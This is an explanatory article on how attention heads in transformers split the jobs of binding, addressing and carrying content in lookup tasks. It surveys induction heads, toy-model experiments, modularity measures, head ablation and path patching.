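# Role separation in attention: what small lookup tasks show, and whether it holds in large language models

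## What does a lookup task require of attention?

Transformers, the neural networks behind today's large language models, use attention to move information from one place in a text to another. To do this, the network has to determine which earlier words to consider, pick out the one that matters, and pass on what that word contains. Role separation means that different parts of the network do these different jobs. To find out whether trained transformers work this way, researchers often start with a lookup task, in which the network must return the item paired with a given cue earlier in the same sequence.

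Take the sequence

a 3 b 7 c 2 b ?

The right continuation is 7, because 7 came after b the first time. The letters are cues and the digits are answers. The pairings change from one sequence to the next, so the network has to get them from the current sequence rather than memorise them. If b had already occurred twice with different digits, the task would need a rule for ties. A common rule is to use the most recent digit. A transformer of reasonable size needs two steps to do this lookup because of how attention computes.

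### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words in ordinary text and single letters and digits here. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, and usually adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. Each position then has its own vector, which a stack of layers updates in sequence. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately.

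A layer reads the vector it receives, computes something from it and adds the result back to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel, since all the layers communicate through it. Whatever one layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. Because the vector has many dimensions, it can hold several pieces of information at once, along different directions, and a later layer can read one without the others. The lookup depends on this because, at the position of the 7, the stream will have to hold both "this is a 7" and "a b came just before".

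After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at each position into a score for every possible next token. The prediction for the question mark therefore comes from the vector at the second b, so the model has to copy information about the 7 there from three positions back.

### One attention head

An attention head is the unit that does the moving. At every position it multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices and gets three vectors. The query represents what this position seeks, the key what the position offers for matching, and the value what the head will copy from it if it matches. Stack the queries, keys and values of all positions into matrices Q, K and V, and the head computes the formula given by Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*:

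softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here d is the number of components in a query or key vector. The product QKᵀ takes the dot product of every query with every key, giving one number per pair of positions, which is large when the two vectors are long and point the same way. Dividing by √d keeps these numbers moderate. If the components of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large dot products would leave training with almost no gradient to follow. In a language model, a mask then sets the number for every later position to minus infinity, so that each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. Softmax raises e to each number and divides by the total, which gives every reading position weights that add up to 1. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) calls the numbers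 before softmax attention scores and those after it attention weights. Last, the head multiplies each value vector by its weight and sums the results. A learned output matrix, which the formula omits, converts the sum into a vector the head can add to the residual stream.

A layer usually has several heads working in parallel (eight in the original transformer), each with its own matrices, and the layer sums their outputs.

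In an attention head, the query and key matrices alone fix the attention weights and so determine where the head reads, while the value and output matrices determine what it moves from there. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this separation with a thought experiment on networks that have only attention layers. If such a network is run once to record all its attention weights, then run again with those weights frozen, the queries and keys no longer matter in the second run, and the output is a linear function of the input tokens. Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value memory in the brain*, make the same division in terms of computer memory, with keys as addresses and values as content. They compare it to a book's index, which helps a reader find a subject but doesn't explain it as the page does. They give a reason for having two mappings, which is that an address should be easy to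 tell from other addresses, while content should be a faithful record.

However, both halves read from the same residual stream. The formula allows the key matrix to pick up content, and the value matrix to pick up information useful only for finding the place.

### Why one head is not enough

If each pair were a single token, as in the sequence a3, b7, c2, b, one head could do the whole lookup. Its key matrix would extract the letter from each token, and its value matrix would extract the digit. The query from the final b would match the key of b7, and the head would retrieve 7.

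The same head fails when the cue and answer are separate tokens. In the first layer, the key at the fourth position is computed from the token 7 and the position number 4, neither of which depends on b. The query from b can match the earlier b at the third position, but the value there encodes b, not the 7 that follows it. The head can also collect the digits, but their keys don't indicate which one belongs to b.

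Elhage and colleagues found signs of this limit in one-layer models trained on ordinary text. These models learn what the paper calls skip-trigrams, in which an earlier word and the current word together raise the chance of a particular next word. But each half of the head involves only two of the three words. A head that raises the chance of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must therefore also raise the chance of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

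*One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves that the size a one-layer model needs for this lookup grows with the length of the sequence. In the proof, which uses the same alternating layout of cues and answers, two people run the model together. Alice knows the answers, which are arbitrary bits. Bob knows the cues, so he knows which answer the final query requires. At the last position, each head computes a ratio of two sums over positions. Each term depends on the token at only one position, so Alice can add up the terms for the answers and send Bob the subtotals, a short message for each head. Bob adds the terms for the cues and finishes the calculation to get the answer. But Alice does not know which bit Bob needs, so her message must contain enough to recover any of them, which takes at least one bit per pair. The number of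 heads times the width of the vectors times the bits of precision must therefore grow in proportion to the length of the sequence. With two layers, a fixed number of heads and a fixed width are enough, with precision that grows only as the logarithm of the length.

The bound concerns growth, so it does not rule out a wide single layer that handles seven tokens. It is consistent with training results, however. In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) generated sequences of characters in which the same character always followed a given trigger character within a sequence, but a different one followed it in the next sequence. Two-layer models with one head per layer predicted these following characters with over 99% accuracy when the triggers were the same in every sequence, and over 95% when the triggers varied too. One-layer models reached about 55%.

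### Binding first, matching second

Two layers succeed because the first can turn separate tokens into something like the fused token b7. At every position, its head attends to the previous position and adds a copy of that token to the residual stream. The stream at the fourth position then holds the token 7 and a mark for b. Similarly, the 3 gets a mark for a, and the 2 gets a mark for c. The cues also get marks from the digits before them, but a query for b does not match those. In the second layer, the head at the final b forms a query for b, matches it to the mark on the 7, and copies the 7 to the end of the sequence.

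Bietti and colleagues write out weights that do this. Let pₜ be the vector that encodes position t, and suppose the first head's query and key matrices combine into a sum of products of the form pₜ pₜ₋₁ᵀ. If the position vectors are close to perpendicular, the score is near 1 when the head reads from position t−1 while at position t, and near 0 otherwise. The head copies a transformed version of the previous token, written b′ for the token b. In a space of many dimensions, a random transformation makes b′ nearly perpendicular to b and to every other token vector. The mark b′ and the 7 can therefore share one stream, and later layers can still distinguish a position that follows b from one that contains b. The second head's combined query and key matrix pairs each cue with its own mark, such as b with b′. The head's output matrix then uses the copied 7 to raise the score of 7 as the next token.

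*How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that two layers with one head each and no feed-forward parts are enough for this task. In the construction behind the theorem, the first layer uses only relative position, while the second compares tokens and does not need position. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) extends the two-layer result to cues several tokens long.

Elhage and colleagues named the second-layer head an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. They found these heads in small models trained on text and reported that large language models form many of them too. When there is no earlier occurrence, the head attends to the first token and contributes nothing. The heads still worked on a string of random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words tend to follow others doesn't help. Trained heads can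 be more complicated than the minimal mechanism, though. In a corrected analysis of their two-layer model, two of the induction heads also relied on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens.

Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, tested whether the mark sits on the answer, using sequences of this form with 32 pairs in each. They trained small attention models until the right answer had a likelihood of practically 100%. Swapping the relevant cue for a wrong token lowered the likelihood to about 5%. They then restored the original signal at a single position, at the entrance to the second layer. Restoring it at the answer's position brought the likelihood back to practically 100%. Restoring it at the cue's own position, or at the final query, left the likelihood between 4% and 6%, no better than restoring nothing.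 So by the time the second layer starts, the relevant information about the cue is at the answer's position.

This is also evidence against another algorithm the models might have learned, which Elhage and colleagues describe. When the residual stream contains position vectors, one head could find the earlier b and copy its position to the end of the sequence, and a second head could use that position to read the token just after b. If the models had worked this way, repair at the final query should have helped.

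The first-layer head only prepares information for the second layer to use. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) took a trained model with 99.99% accuracy and removed the first-layer heads' direct contribution to the output, while keeping the second layer's attention and values unchanged. Accuracy fell to 99.98%.

### What mixing the roles costs

The key matrix should read only the mark, because anything else it picks up can take weight away from the right answer. If the second-layer head gives the right one of the three answer positions a score of 4 (after the division by √d) and the other two a score of 0, the 7 gets e⁴ / (e⁴ + 2), or about 54.6 / 56.6 = 0.965 of the weight. The stream at the last answer, one of the two wrong positions, holds the digit 2 as well as the mark for c. If the key matrix picks up the digit too, that might add 2 to the position's score. The sum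 of the exponentials would then rise by e² − 1, about 6.4, and the weight on the 7 would fall to 0.867.

| Answer position | Mark it carries | Clean score | Clean weight | Score with leak | Weight with leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | a | 0 | 0.018 | 0 | 0.016 |
| 7 | b | 4 | 0.965 | 4 | 0.867 |
| 2 | c | 0 | 0.018 | 2 | 0.117 |

The head still mostly copies 7, so a model that picks the most likely token would still be right. But the copied vector is now almost one-eighth "2", and the error grows with the number of pairs. With 32 pairs, one score of 4 against 31 zeros gives the right answer a weight of only 0.64. If a leak of 2 reaches all 31 wrong keys, the weight drops to 0.19. A network can sharpen its attention by making its scores larger. Doubling them raises the weight from 0.64 to 0.99 in the clean case, but only from 0.19 to 0.64 in the leaky case, because it also doubles the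 leak.

*Attention as Binding* (Dhayalkar, 2026) describes this kind of failure in general terms. It treats queries and keys as roles and values as the fillers of those roles, and predicts interference where keys are far from perpendicular to one another or where roles and fillers become entangled. The paper is conceptual and does not measure how large such leaks are in trained models, so the figures above illustrate a mechanism but do not estimate its size. They do show that a leak can reduce precision substantially before it causes any wrong answers, so accuracy alone may not reveal it.

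### Four jobs

The example involves four jobs. Binding attaches the cue to its answer, here by writing the mark for b onto the 7. Filtering excludes whatever should not count. Addressing selects the position to read by matching the query b against the marks. Carrying content brings the 7 to the position where the model makes its prediction.

Filtering is the easiest to overlook because the table above assumes it has already happened. The final b can attend to seven positions, including itself, but only three hold answers. If the four cue positions also had a score of 0, the weight on the 7 would be 0.90 instead of 0.965. To reach 0.965, the head has to give the cue positions scores well below zero. Filtering is also needed within each position, where the key matrix should ignore the digit and the value matrix should ignore the mark. The causal mask does a small part of the filtering automatically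 by blocking later positions.

The jobs do not correspond one-to-one with the matrices. Binding takes a whole first-layer head, which itself does some addressing (by position) and carries some content (the cue). In the second layer, the key matrix contributes to both filtering and addressing, so a fault in one shows up as a fault in the other. It is a separate measurement problem to determine whether a trained network keeps these jobs apart and whether one can change without the others.

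A layer other than attention can do the binding. Arora and colleagues also trained Based, an architecture that alternates a simplified form of attention with short convolutions, which blend each token with its immediate neighbours. Based learned the lookup almost perfectly. The convolution added information about the cue to the answer token, and the attention layer did the retrieval. When the researchers shortened the convolution so that it no longer reached the previous token, performance fell to nearly zero.

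## Why study role separation on small synthetic tasks?

A toy model is a small network trained on an artificial task whose rules the experimenter knows completely, such as continuing "a 3 b 7 c 2 b ?" with 7. Researchers can check whether binding, filtering, addressing and content sit in separate parts of a toy model. The same checks take a lot of compute or are hard to interpret in a model trained on ordinary text.

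### What a toy model makes testable

In a lookup task, the experimenter knows which position holds the answer to every query, and so can check whether a head attends to the right place. Ordinary text has no such labels, so *Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) used a rule of thumb to measure recall on the Pile, a large collection of English text. A token counted as a recall if it completed a pair of tokens that had already occurred in the passage, provided the pair had occurred at most 1,250 times in the training data. The limit excludes common pairs such as "of the", which a model can simply memorise. The rule picked out 6.4% of the tokens. It misses recalls in which the wording changes, and some of the tokens it picks out may be easy to guess from the topic or the grammar.

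Knowing the task's rule leaves few enough candidate algorithms that researchers can test which one a network has learned, as Arora, Rathi and colleagues did with their restoration experiment.

A toy model also has few enough parts to test all of them. The usual test is ablation, which means removing a part's output, or replacing it with an average, to see what the model loses. Two heads may do the same job, in which case removing either one alone changes little, so researchers also need to remove heads in combination. In a two-layer model with four heads per layer, they can try all 256 combinations of heads to keep or remove. Pythia 410M, a public language model that *DART* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses for comparison, has 24 layers of 16 heads, which makes 384 heads and 73,536 pairs of heads.

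Ablations can also be harder to interpret in a language model. Qian and colleagues added an attention-like branch to Mamba-2, a state space model, which compresses what it has read into a memory of fixed size. On a synthetic recall task, the full model scored at least 95.9% in all nine settings, and removing the branch after training cut this to about 1% or less in eight of them. In a model with 795 million parameters trained on the Pile, the same removal had uneven effects. Accuracy at extracting facts from web pages fell from 56.5% to 17.3%. On one test of finding an item in a 1,024-token passage, it fell from 60.6% to 11.6%, but on another it fell only from 100% to 99.8%. The last result shows that the rest of the network can do that task without the branch, but not whether it does so when the branch is present. The language model differed from the synthetic-task model in size, settings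 and training data, so text alone may not explain the contrast.

Toy models train quickly enough that researchers can repeat the training with many seeds, the random numbers that set a network's starting weights and the order of its data. Many runs are needed to show that training tends to produce role separation, because a single run shows only that it can. In *Tasklets*, Zuhri, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) trained 24 architectures on 16 small tasks, at about seven minutes a run on one consumer graphics card. All 1,152 runs took about 134 hours, and at that rate 100 seeds of one model would take less than 12 hours. They trained each combination of architecture and task at three learning rates and reported only the best run, whereas a study of role separation would have to keep every run, including those that solved the task in an unusual way. Qian and colleagues trained each of their language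 models on about 100 billion tokens and report one model per size and architecture, so if two of those models divide their roles differently, the seed could be the reason.

The fourth advantage is that the experimenter can change one property of the data without changing the rest. Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of Attention Versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning*, use a prediction task in which a network sees a stream of inputs and responses, and a routing rule determines which input produced each response. If every response comes from the input beside it, the network only has to keep updating its estimate of how inputs relate to responses. If the response comes from an input at some earlier position, the network must also match the response to that input, which resembles binding. If the route depends on what the inputs contain, the network has to search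 for the right input, which is addressing. In their analysis, state space models have a memory advantage in the positional version, and softmax attention has an exponential advantage in width in the content-dependent version. To run the same comparison on language models, a researcher would have to alter a whole corpus and train again. Editing the prompts of a trained model takes far less work, but it can't show how the training data shaped the model.

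### Recall and permutation tasks

"a 3 b 7 c 2 b ?" is an example of single-query recall, in which a list of pairs precedes one cue. Earlier versions often used fewer than 50 different tokens and kept the query in a fixed place. Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues found this too easy to reflect the differences between architectures that they saw in real text, so they proposed multi-query recall. After

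A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2

the cues A, C, F, E and B require the answers 4, 6, 1, 2 and 3. The queries come at varying positions, and the vocabulary in their experiments had 8,192 tokens.

Qian and colleagues use a strict construction for sequences of length L containing R pairs. They draw R different cues k₁, …, k_R from one vocabulary and R different answers v₁, …, v_R from another that shares no tokens with it. The pairs fill the first 2R positions, with kᵢ at position 2i − 1 and vᵢ at position 2i. The cues then appear again as queries, in shuffled order, at R of the odd positions from 2R + 1 to L − 1. Random tokens fill the remaining positions, because a blank background would make the queries easy to spot. The model must predict the matching answer at each query, and the training loss includes only these predictions.

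With L = 256 and R = 64, the pairs take up the first half of the sequence and the queries fill all 64 available places in the second half. A model that encoded which 64 answers were in the sequence, but not which cue each belonged to, would be right about once in 64 tries. High accuracy therefore requires addressing as well as content. The separate vocabularies for cues and answers make measurement easier, because a vector that encodes a cue can't also encode an answer.

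*Tasklets* includes two harder versions. Noisy recall inserts distractor tokens, which can fall between a cue and its answer. A first-layer head that always attends to the previous position would then often bind the answer to a distractor. In fuzzy recall, cues and answers can be longer than one token, so the network has to bind whole phrases. Scores on these tasks can be much lower than the accuracy on individual answers, because a sequence counts as correct only if every answer in it is right. A model that got each of 32 answers right 99% of the time, independently, would score 72%.

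In permutation lookup, the cue is a position. The model sees a list of numbers and a permutation, and must write the numbers in the new order. If each entry of the permutation gives the position to copy from, the list 14 9 22 with the permutation 2 3 1 becomes 9 22 14. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) trained a two-layer transformer with one head per layer on this task, using a new permutation for every sequence. The model first learned to copy the right numbers in the wrong order. It could therefore copy content before it had learned to select the right position to copy from, which a task with only one number to copy would not have shown.

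Recall and permutation lookup require different kinds of addressing. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (2025) proves that if a head attends purely by token identity, shuffling the earlier tokens doesn't change the output of a model built on it. Such a head can match a cue to its mark, but it can't identify which token is third.

### What makes the test fair

Modularity is role separation in which one part can change or disappear with little effect on the jobs of the others. A task can test for modularity only if it contains at least two jobs that can vary independently. If the answer to b were always 7 and always in fourth place, a part that found the fourth place and a part that produced a 7 would behave identically, and no experiment within the task could tell addressing from content. Drawing new pairs for each sequence lets the experimenter vary an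 answer's position and its value separately.

The task should also make the jobs share the same vectors, as they do in the residual stream. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020) found that networks tended not to separate functions adequately when the functions shared their inputs and outputs. A task that gave each job its own input and output would not include this difficulty.

The task must also rule out shortcuts, because we can't learn how a network divides up a lookup if it never performs one. One shortcut is to memorise the pairs. Tong, Lotfi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Importance of Gating*, made this measurable by giving each of P items a permanent label, plus or minus, and flipping each label shown in the sequence with probability ε. The correct answer is the label as shown. A network that memorises the permanent labels is therefore right with probability 1 − ε, while one that looks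 the label up can always be right. At ε = 0.1, a network could score 90% without any lookup, but at ε = 0.5, memorising is no better than guessing.

Training can settle on the shortcut even when the network is able to do the lookup. Tong and colleagues analysed a simplified state space model in which only a fraction α of an earlier item's signal survives until the query. At the start of training, lookup's contribution grows faster than memory's if α is above roughly √((1 − 2ε)/P), which is about 0.09 for P = 100 items and ε = 0.1. Below this threshold the model memorises first, and the time it needs to get past this stage grows as 1/(α log(1/α)) when α is small. The attention formula has no such decay, so the threshold doesn't carry over to a plain transformer. But the analysis shows why a model's failure to learn lookup is weak evidence that its architecture can't do it.

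Position can be a shortcut as well. You, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing and Mitigating the Local Pattern Shortcuts of Mamba*, trained the 130-million-parameter version of Mamba, a state space model, on multi-query recall with the pairs in different places. These are the accuracies, in percent:

| Place of the pairs in training | Tested at the start | Tested at the end | Tested scattered |
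|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 99.72 | 15.44 | 22.37 |
| End | 82.64 | 99.35 | 54.08 |
| Scattered | 90.80 | 78.09 | 80.98 |

The model trained with pairs at the start of the sequence scored almost perfectly when tested with pairs there, but did worse when they were moved. You et al. rewrote the model's computation as a table of weights, comparable to attention weights, and found that it still gave most weight to the beginning of the sequence when the pairs were elsewhere. Scattering the pairs during training made the results more even, though none exceeded 91%. In another test, a model trained on single-token answers scored 0% on two-token answers. This is weaker evidence of a shortcut, because the model had never been trained to produce a second token.

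Transformers can also learn different rules that fit the training data equally well. In one informal experiment, small transformers learned to continue a block of six letters that occurred four times in a row. A one-layer model, modified so that its keys could include the previous token, reached a test loss of 1.24, and an ordinary two-layer model reached 1.40. On strings with two different blocks, such as XYZRSTABCDEF, the two-layer model strongly favoured going back to XYZRST, with a loss of 0.73 against 6.42 for repeating ABCDEF. The one-layer model leaned towards repeating ABCDEF, with a loss of 0.73 against 0.99 for going back to XYZRST. In training, the first block and the latest block had always been the same, so "copy the first" and "copy the latest" gave the same predictions, and comparing test losses alone would not have revealed the difference.

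Finally, the network needs enough capacity for both a shared and a separated solution. If only one fits, the outcome reflects the architecture and tells us little about which solution training favours. *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers* (2024) found that each head handled several subtasks when the model had fewer than three heads. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) reports the clearest separation with three heads, one for each of three subtasks. The two-layer lookup model with one head per layer has the opposite problem. A small single layer can't do the lookup, so binding and matching have to go into different layers, and finding them there isn't evidence that training favours separation. Whether the second head's key matrix ignores content remains an open question in such a model.

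A model may still fail to learn a task that it has the capacity to solve. When Qian and colleagues let the added branch of their architecture share a vector for reading values with the rest of the network, it learned recall almost perfectly. When they gave the branch its own vector, accuracy was 0% at every width and length they tried. The separate vector could have had the same weights as the shared one, so the capacity was there, but training never found that solution.

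### Models with the circuit built in

A researcher can write a circuit first instead of training a network and searching for its circuit. Tracr, a compiler published in 2023, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer that carries it out. Because the program specifies what each part of the model does, compiled models are a good way to test measures of role separation. If a measure finds no separation in a model whose program puts addressing and content in different parts, the measure is wrong. Passing the test is less informative, because compiled weights are much tidier than trained ones and a measure may work only on tidy weights.

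InterpBench, a 2024 collection of semi-synthetic transformers, addresses this weakness. The models are trained by gradient descent, with an objective that also requires their internal components to respond to swapped signals as a chosen circuit would. Their weights look more like those of an ordinary network, and the researcher still knows the circuit.

Neither kind of model can show which division of roles training would produce, because the researcher chose the division in both. On that question, a hand-written solution is useful only as a prediction to compare with a network trained on the task alone. *What Can Transformer Learn with Varying Depth?* (2024) compared a construction that first copies tokens and then matches them with a trained two-layer transformer, using sequences such as "A=1B=2A=". The trained model's first-layer attention maps showed similar copying, including a copy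 of the cue A to the last position, where the model has to produce the answer. This resemblance supports the construction, but attention maps show only which positions a head reads from. To find out whether the model depends on those copies, a researcher would have to remove them and see whether the answer changes.

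## What counts as modularity in attention, and how is it measured?

Roles in a transformer can separate between the query, key and value projections of one head, between heads, and between layers. In the two-layer solution to "a 3 b 7 c 2 b ?", binding and matching are in different layers. If the second-layer head's keys hold only the marks and its values only the digits, addressing and content are also separate within that head. A model that has to follow two lookup rules could use a different head for each. Separation in one of these places is weak evidence of separation in the others, since a model might keep binding and matching in different layers while the second-layer head's keys still contain information about the digits.

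### What the three projections carry

The architecture gives every attention head separate query, key and value matrices. These matrices differ even before training, when their weights are random. The empirical question is whether they carry different information after training.

One approach is to remove the separate query, key and value matrices. Kayyam, Gopal and Lewis (2026) did this in *Do Transformers Need Three Projections?*, using five tasks on lists of digits, such as reversing a list or swapping its halves. Average accuracy was 0.758 with three separate matrices, 0.751 when keys and values shared one, 0.724 when queries and keys shared one, and 0.651 when all three shared one. In a language model with 300 million parameters, sharing a matrix between keys and values raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by only 3.1%.

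The shared version can still keep addressing separate from content. Like the residual stream, the shared vector has room for both the mark and the digit, so the query could match only the mark while the head's output matrix passed on only the digit. Separate matrices are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for role separation.

Another approach is to compare the trained matrices. *Q-First* (2026) uses stable rank, roughly the number of directions along which a matrix acts strongly. In a fully trained model with 1,024 dimensions, the value matrix had about three times the stable rank of the query and key matrices. In a model of the same design trained on only 372 million tokens, the three were about equal, so the difference comes from longer training, not the architecture. But stable rank does not measure how many directions the model needs. Cutting the query and key matrices down to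 rank 48, close to a measured stable rank of 47.6, raised the model's prediction error by 1.92 bits per byte of text.

Neither approach identifies the information in each projection. In a small enough model, researchers can plot this information, as *Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers* (2026) does for a task in which a plus sign has to retrieve the most recent even number. *Tracing distinguishability through transformer processing with stochastic LayerNorm* (2026) measures it numerically by treating each residual-stream vector as a small cloud of possible vectors and computing how much two clouds overlap after a projection. A projection can merge two distinct clouds, but it can't create a new distinction between them.

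In the lookup task, we could compare a 7 marked b, a 7 marked c and a 2 marked b. A clean key projection would give the two 7s different keys and the two tokens marked b the same key. A clean value projection would give the two 7s the same value and the two tokens marked b different values. But the measure shows only what information the keys and values contain, not whether the model uses it. The keys might retain the digit along a direction that no query matches, in which case it would not affect the attention scores.

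### Clusters in the weights

Structural modularity means that a network's weights form groups with strong connections inside each group and weak connections between groups. Lookup tasks test for functional modularity, which means that changing one part harms only that part's job. Researchers can measure structural modularity without running the network, but they have to intervene on the network to measure functional modularity.

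Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, turned networks into graphs in which neurons are points and the absolute value of each weight is the strength of a connection. Spectral clustering, which works from the eigenvectors of a matrix built from these connections, then divided the neurons into groups X₁, …, X_k. The normalised cut scores the division:

n-cut = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ, rest) / vol(Xᵢ)

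Here W is the total strength of the connections that leave group Xᵢ, and vol is the total strength of all the connections of neurons in the group. If a group's connections total 20 and 5 of that leads outside, the group contributes 5/20 = 0.25 to the sum. A lower sum means the groups are more clearly separated.

Any uneven set of weights produces some clusters by chance, so Filan and colleagues also shuffled the weights within each layer and measured again. Large image classifiers were reliably more clusterable than 99 of 100 shuffled copies. The score can still be misleading, because some smaller networks had an n-cut near zero when a few neurons had become almost disconnected from the rest, however the other neurons were organised.

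A real cluster may also have no distinct function. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) removed clusters of neurons from image classifiers and compared the damage with the damage from removing 19 random groups of the same size in the same layer. The clusters ranked among the most damaging groups more often than expected by chance, but removing them did not always do more damage on average than removing random groups.

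For attention heads, the natural graph connects heads that write to the residual stream with later heads that read from it. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, scores each connection with

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

where W is the matrix through which one head writes, R is the matrix through which the other reads, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. C is high when the directions in which the first head writes most strongly are also those that the second reads most strongly. If the orientation is random, C² averages 1/d, where d is the width of the stream. In the lookup model, we'd expect a high score between the first-layer head's output and the second-layer head's keys, since the mark has to travel along that connection.

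The scores grouped the heads into communities. One community contained all five induction heads and two of the three "name-mover" heads from a different known circuit, and removing it cut the model's copying from context by 94.7%. The community is therefore necessary for copying, but its mixed membership suggests that it does more than copy. The map also shows only which channels the weights permit, so a strong connection may carry nothing on a given input.

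### Similar heads and clear patterns

Researchers also compare heads' outputs, since two heads seem redundant if they produce almost the same output on every input. In *MJev-Spatial* (2026), a model for spatial questions has 16 heads that score candidate answers. Across pairs of these heads, the cosine similarity of the outputs averaged 0.994 to 0.999, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. Removing a single head still changed some of the model's multi-step answers. Cosine similarity ignores vector length, and the heads differed in how strongly they responded.

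Attention maps are also an unreliable guide to which heads matter. The review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes an earlier experiment on the 48 heads of a six-layer translation model, in which some heads with clear attention patterns were dispensable and some with hard-to-interpret patterns were critical. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy in language models, used ablation to find an influential head that none of its six measures of attention patterns had identified.

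### Removing heads: an invented example

Suppose a model has two heads and two lookup rules. In "a 3 b 7 c 2", the name rule returns the digit after a given letter, and the position rule returns, say, the third digit. The scores below are invented, and on their scale 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing.

| Heads removed | Split model: name rule | Split model: position rule | Duplicate model: name rule | Duplicate model: position rule |
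|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Head 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Head 2 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each head in the split model follows one rule, but both heads in the duplicate model can follow both rules, so only removing both heads shows that the model needs them. If three heads could do the same job, even removing them two at a time would not reveal the redundancy. In language models, other parts may also compensate for a missing head, an effect known as self-repair.

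The split model shows a double dissociation, in which each of two removals harms a different job and spares the other. A dissociation in one direction is weaker evidence because one job may be more fragile. Suppose that removing head 1 lowers the name score by 60 points and the position score by 5, while removing head 2 lowers the same scores by 50 and 10. Testing only head 1 would suggest that it specializes in names. Since removing head 2 has much the same effect, both heads probably support both rules, and the name rule depends on them more.

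Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, turn this into a double dissociation index. It is the smaller of the two intended drops in accuracy minus the larger of the two unintended drops, or zero if the result is negative. The split model scores 1 − 0 = 1, and the duplicate model scores 0. In the case of unequal fragility, 0.10 − 0.50 is negative, so the index is also 0.

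*Gotta Catch them all* reports that 26 of 96 heads selectively disrupted one of the study's three categories when removed, and that none selectively disrupted either of the other two. The 26 heads may be specialists, but the same pattern would appear if that category were easier to disrupt than the others.

Removing heads one at a time can also miss heads that matter together but are not backups for one another. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) examined vision-language models when a picture conflicted with what the model had learned about the world. In Qwen-VL 7B, removing a group of 21 heads changed the model's answer on some examples, and in 85.5% of those examples, removing any one of them alone did not. Single removals did reduce the margin in favour of the original answer, so each head contributed a little, and the answer changed only when enough heads were removed. In PaliGemma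 3B, no single removal changed the answer in 35.3% of such examples, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect. Recording the margin as well as the answer therefore helps to distinguish heads that each contribute a little from heads that fully back one another up.

*Deneb-Vritra* (2026) measured how often a model with 448 heads took a shortcut through names, and found a similarly spread-out effect. The largest single-head effect was 8.8 percentage points. The top ten heads accounted for 29% of the total positive effect and the top twenty for 44%. The study also compared the results of removing heads cumulatively with those of removing random sets of the same size. This control is necessary because removing many heads damages a model regardless of what those heads do.

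When two heads back each other up, removing both does more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone. In the duplicate model, the joint damage is 100 and the separate damages add up to 0. *Gotta Catch them all* instead calls a pair redundant when the joint effect is smaller than the sum, and describes three such heads as interchangeable backups. For one pair, the joint change in the model's output was 0.004 and the two separate changes added up to 0.019, so at least one head had a larger effect when removed alone than the pair had when removed together. That pattern fits heads that partly cancel each other better than heads that replace each other.

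Even a specialized attention head may have a different function from the one researchers assign to it. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) looked for heads that help language models work out which meaning of an ambiguous word applies. In a model with 14 million parameters, the candidate heads were sensitive to changes in the word's position and in parts of speech, which suggests that they performed a lower-level function that disambiguation requires. The heads in a 410-million-parameter model were more robust, but removing them had about a thirtieth of the effect seen in the smaller model.

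The invented example divides the heads by rule, not by the jobs within a lookup. Those jobs are binding, addressing and carrying content. They happen in sequence, so losing any one of them ruins the answer, and final accuracy can't show a double dissociation between them. The researcher needs a separate measure for each job. If a removal damages only addressing, the head should copy a digit intact from the wrong position. If it damages only content, the attention weights should stay on the 7, but the copied vector should no longer encode a 7.

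### Path patching

Path patching can separate these jobs because it changes one connection and leaves the parts at both ends in place. The researcher runs a model on two inputs and inserts the signal from one run into the other, only at the chosen connection. For example, the first input could be "a 3 b 7 c 2 b ?" and the second could swap two cues to give "a 3 c 7 b 2 b ?". In the second run, the first-layer head marks the 7 with c and the 2 with b. The researcher inserts this head's outputs into the first run, but only where they feed the second-layer head's keys. If the model's roles are cleanly separated, its answer should change from 7 to 2, because the b mark is now on the 2. If the same outputs are inserted only where they feed the values, the answer should remain 7.

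*HydraHead* (2026) describes patching as an established method and cites an analysis of the small language model GPT-2. In that analysis, the circuit for identifying the indirect object of a sentence consists of 26 heads, grouped into seven classes by function.

The result of path patching depends on the second sequence. If that sequence also had a 5 in place of the 7, a changed answer could come from the address or the content. Path patching can't detect the effect of anything that is the same in both sequences. The original signal can also bypass the patched connection through a second route, which makes a connection the model normally uses seem unimportant.

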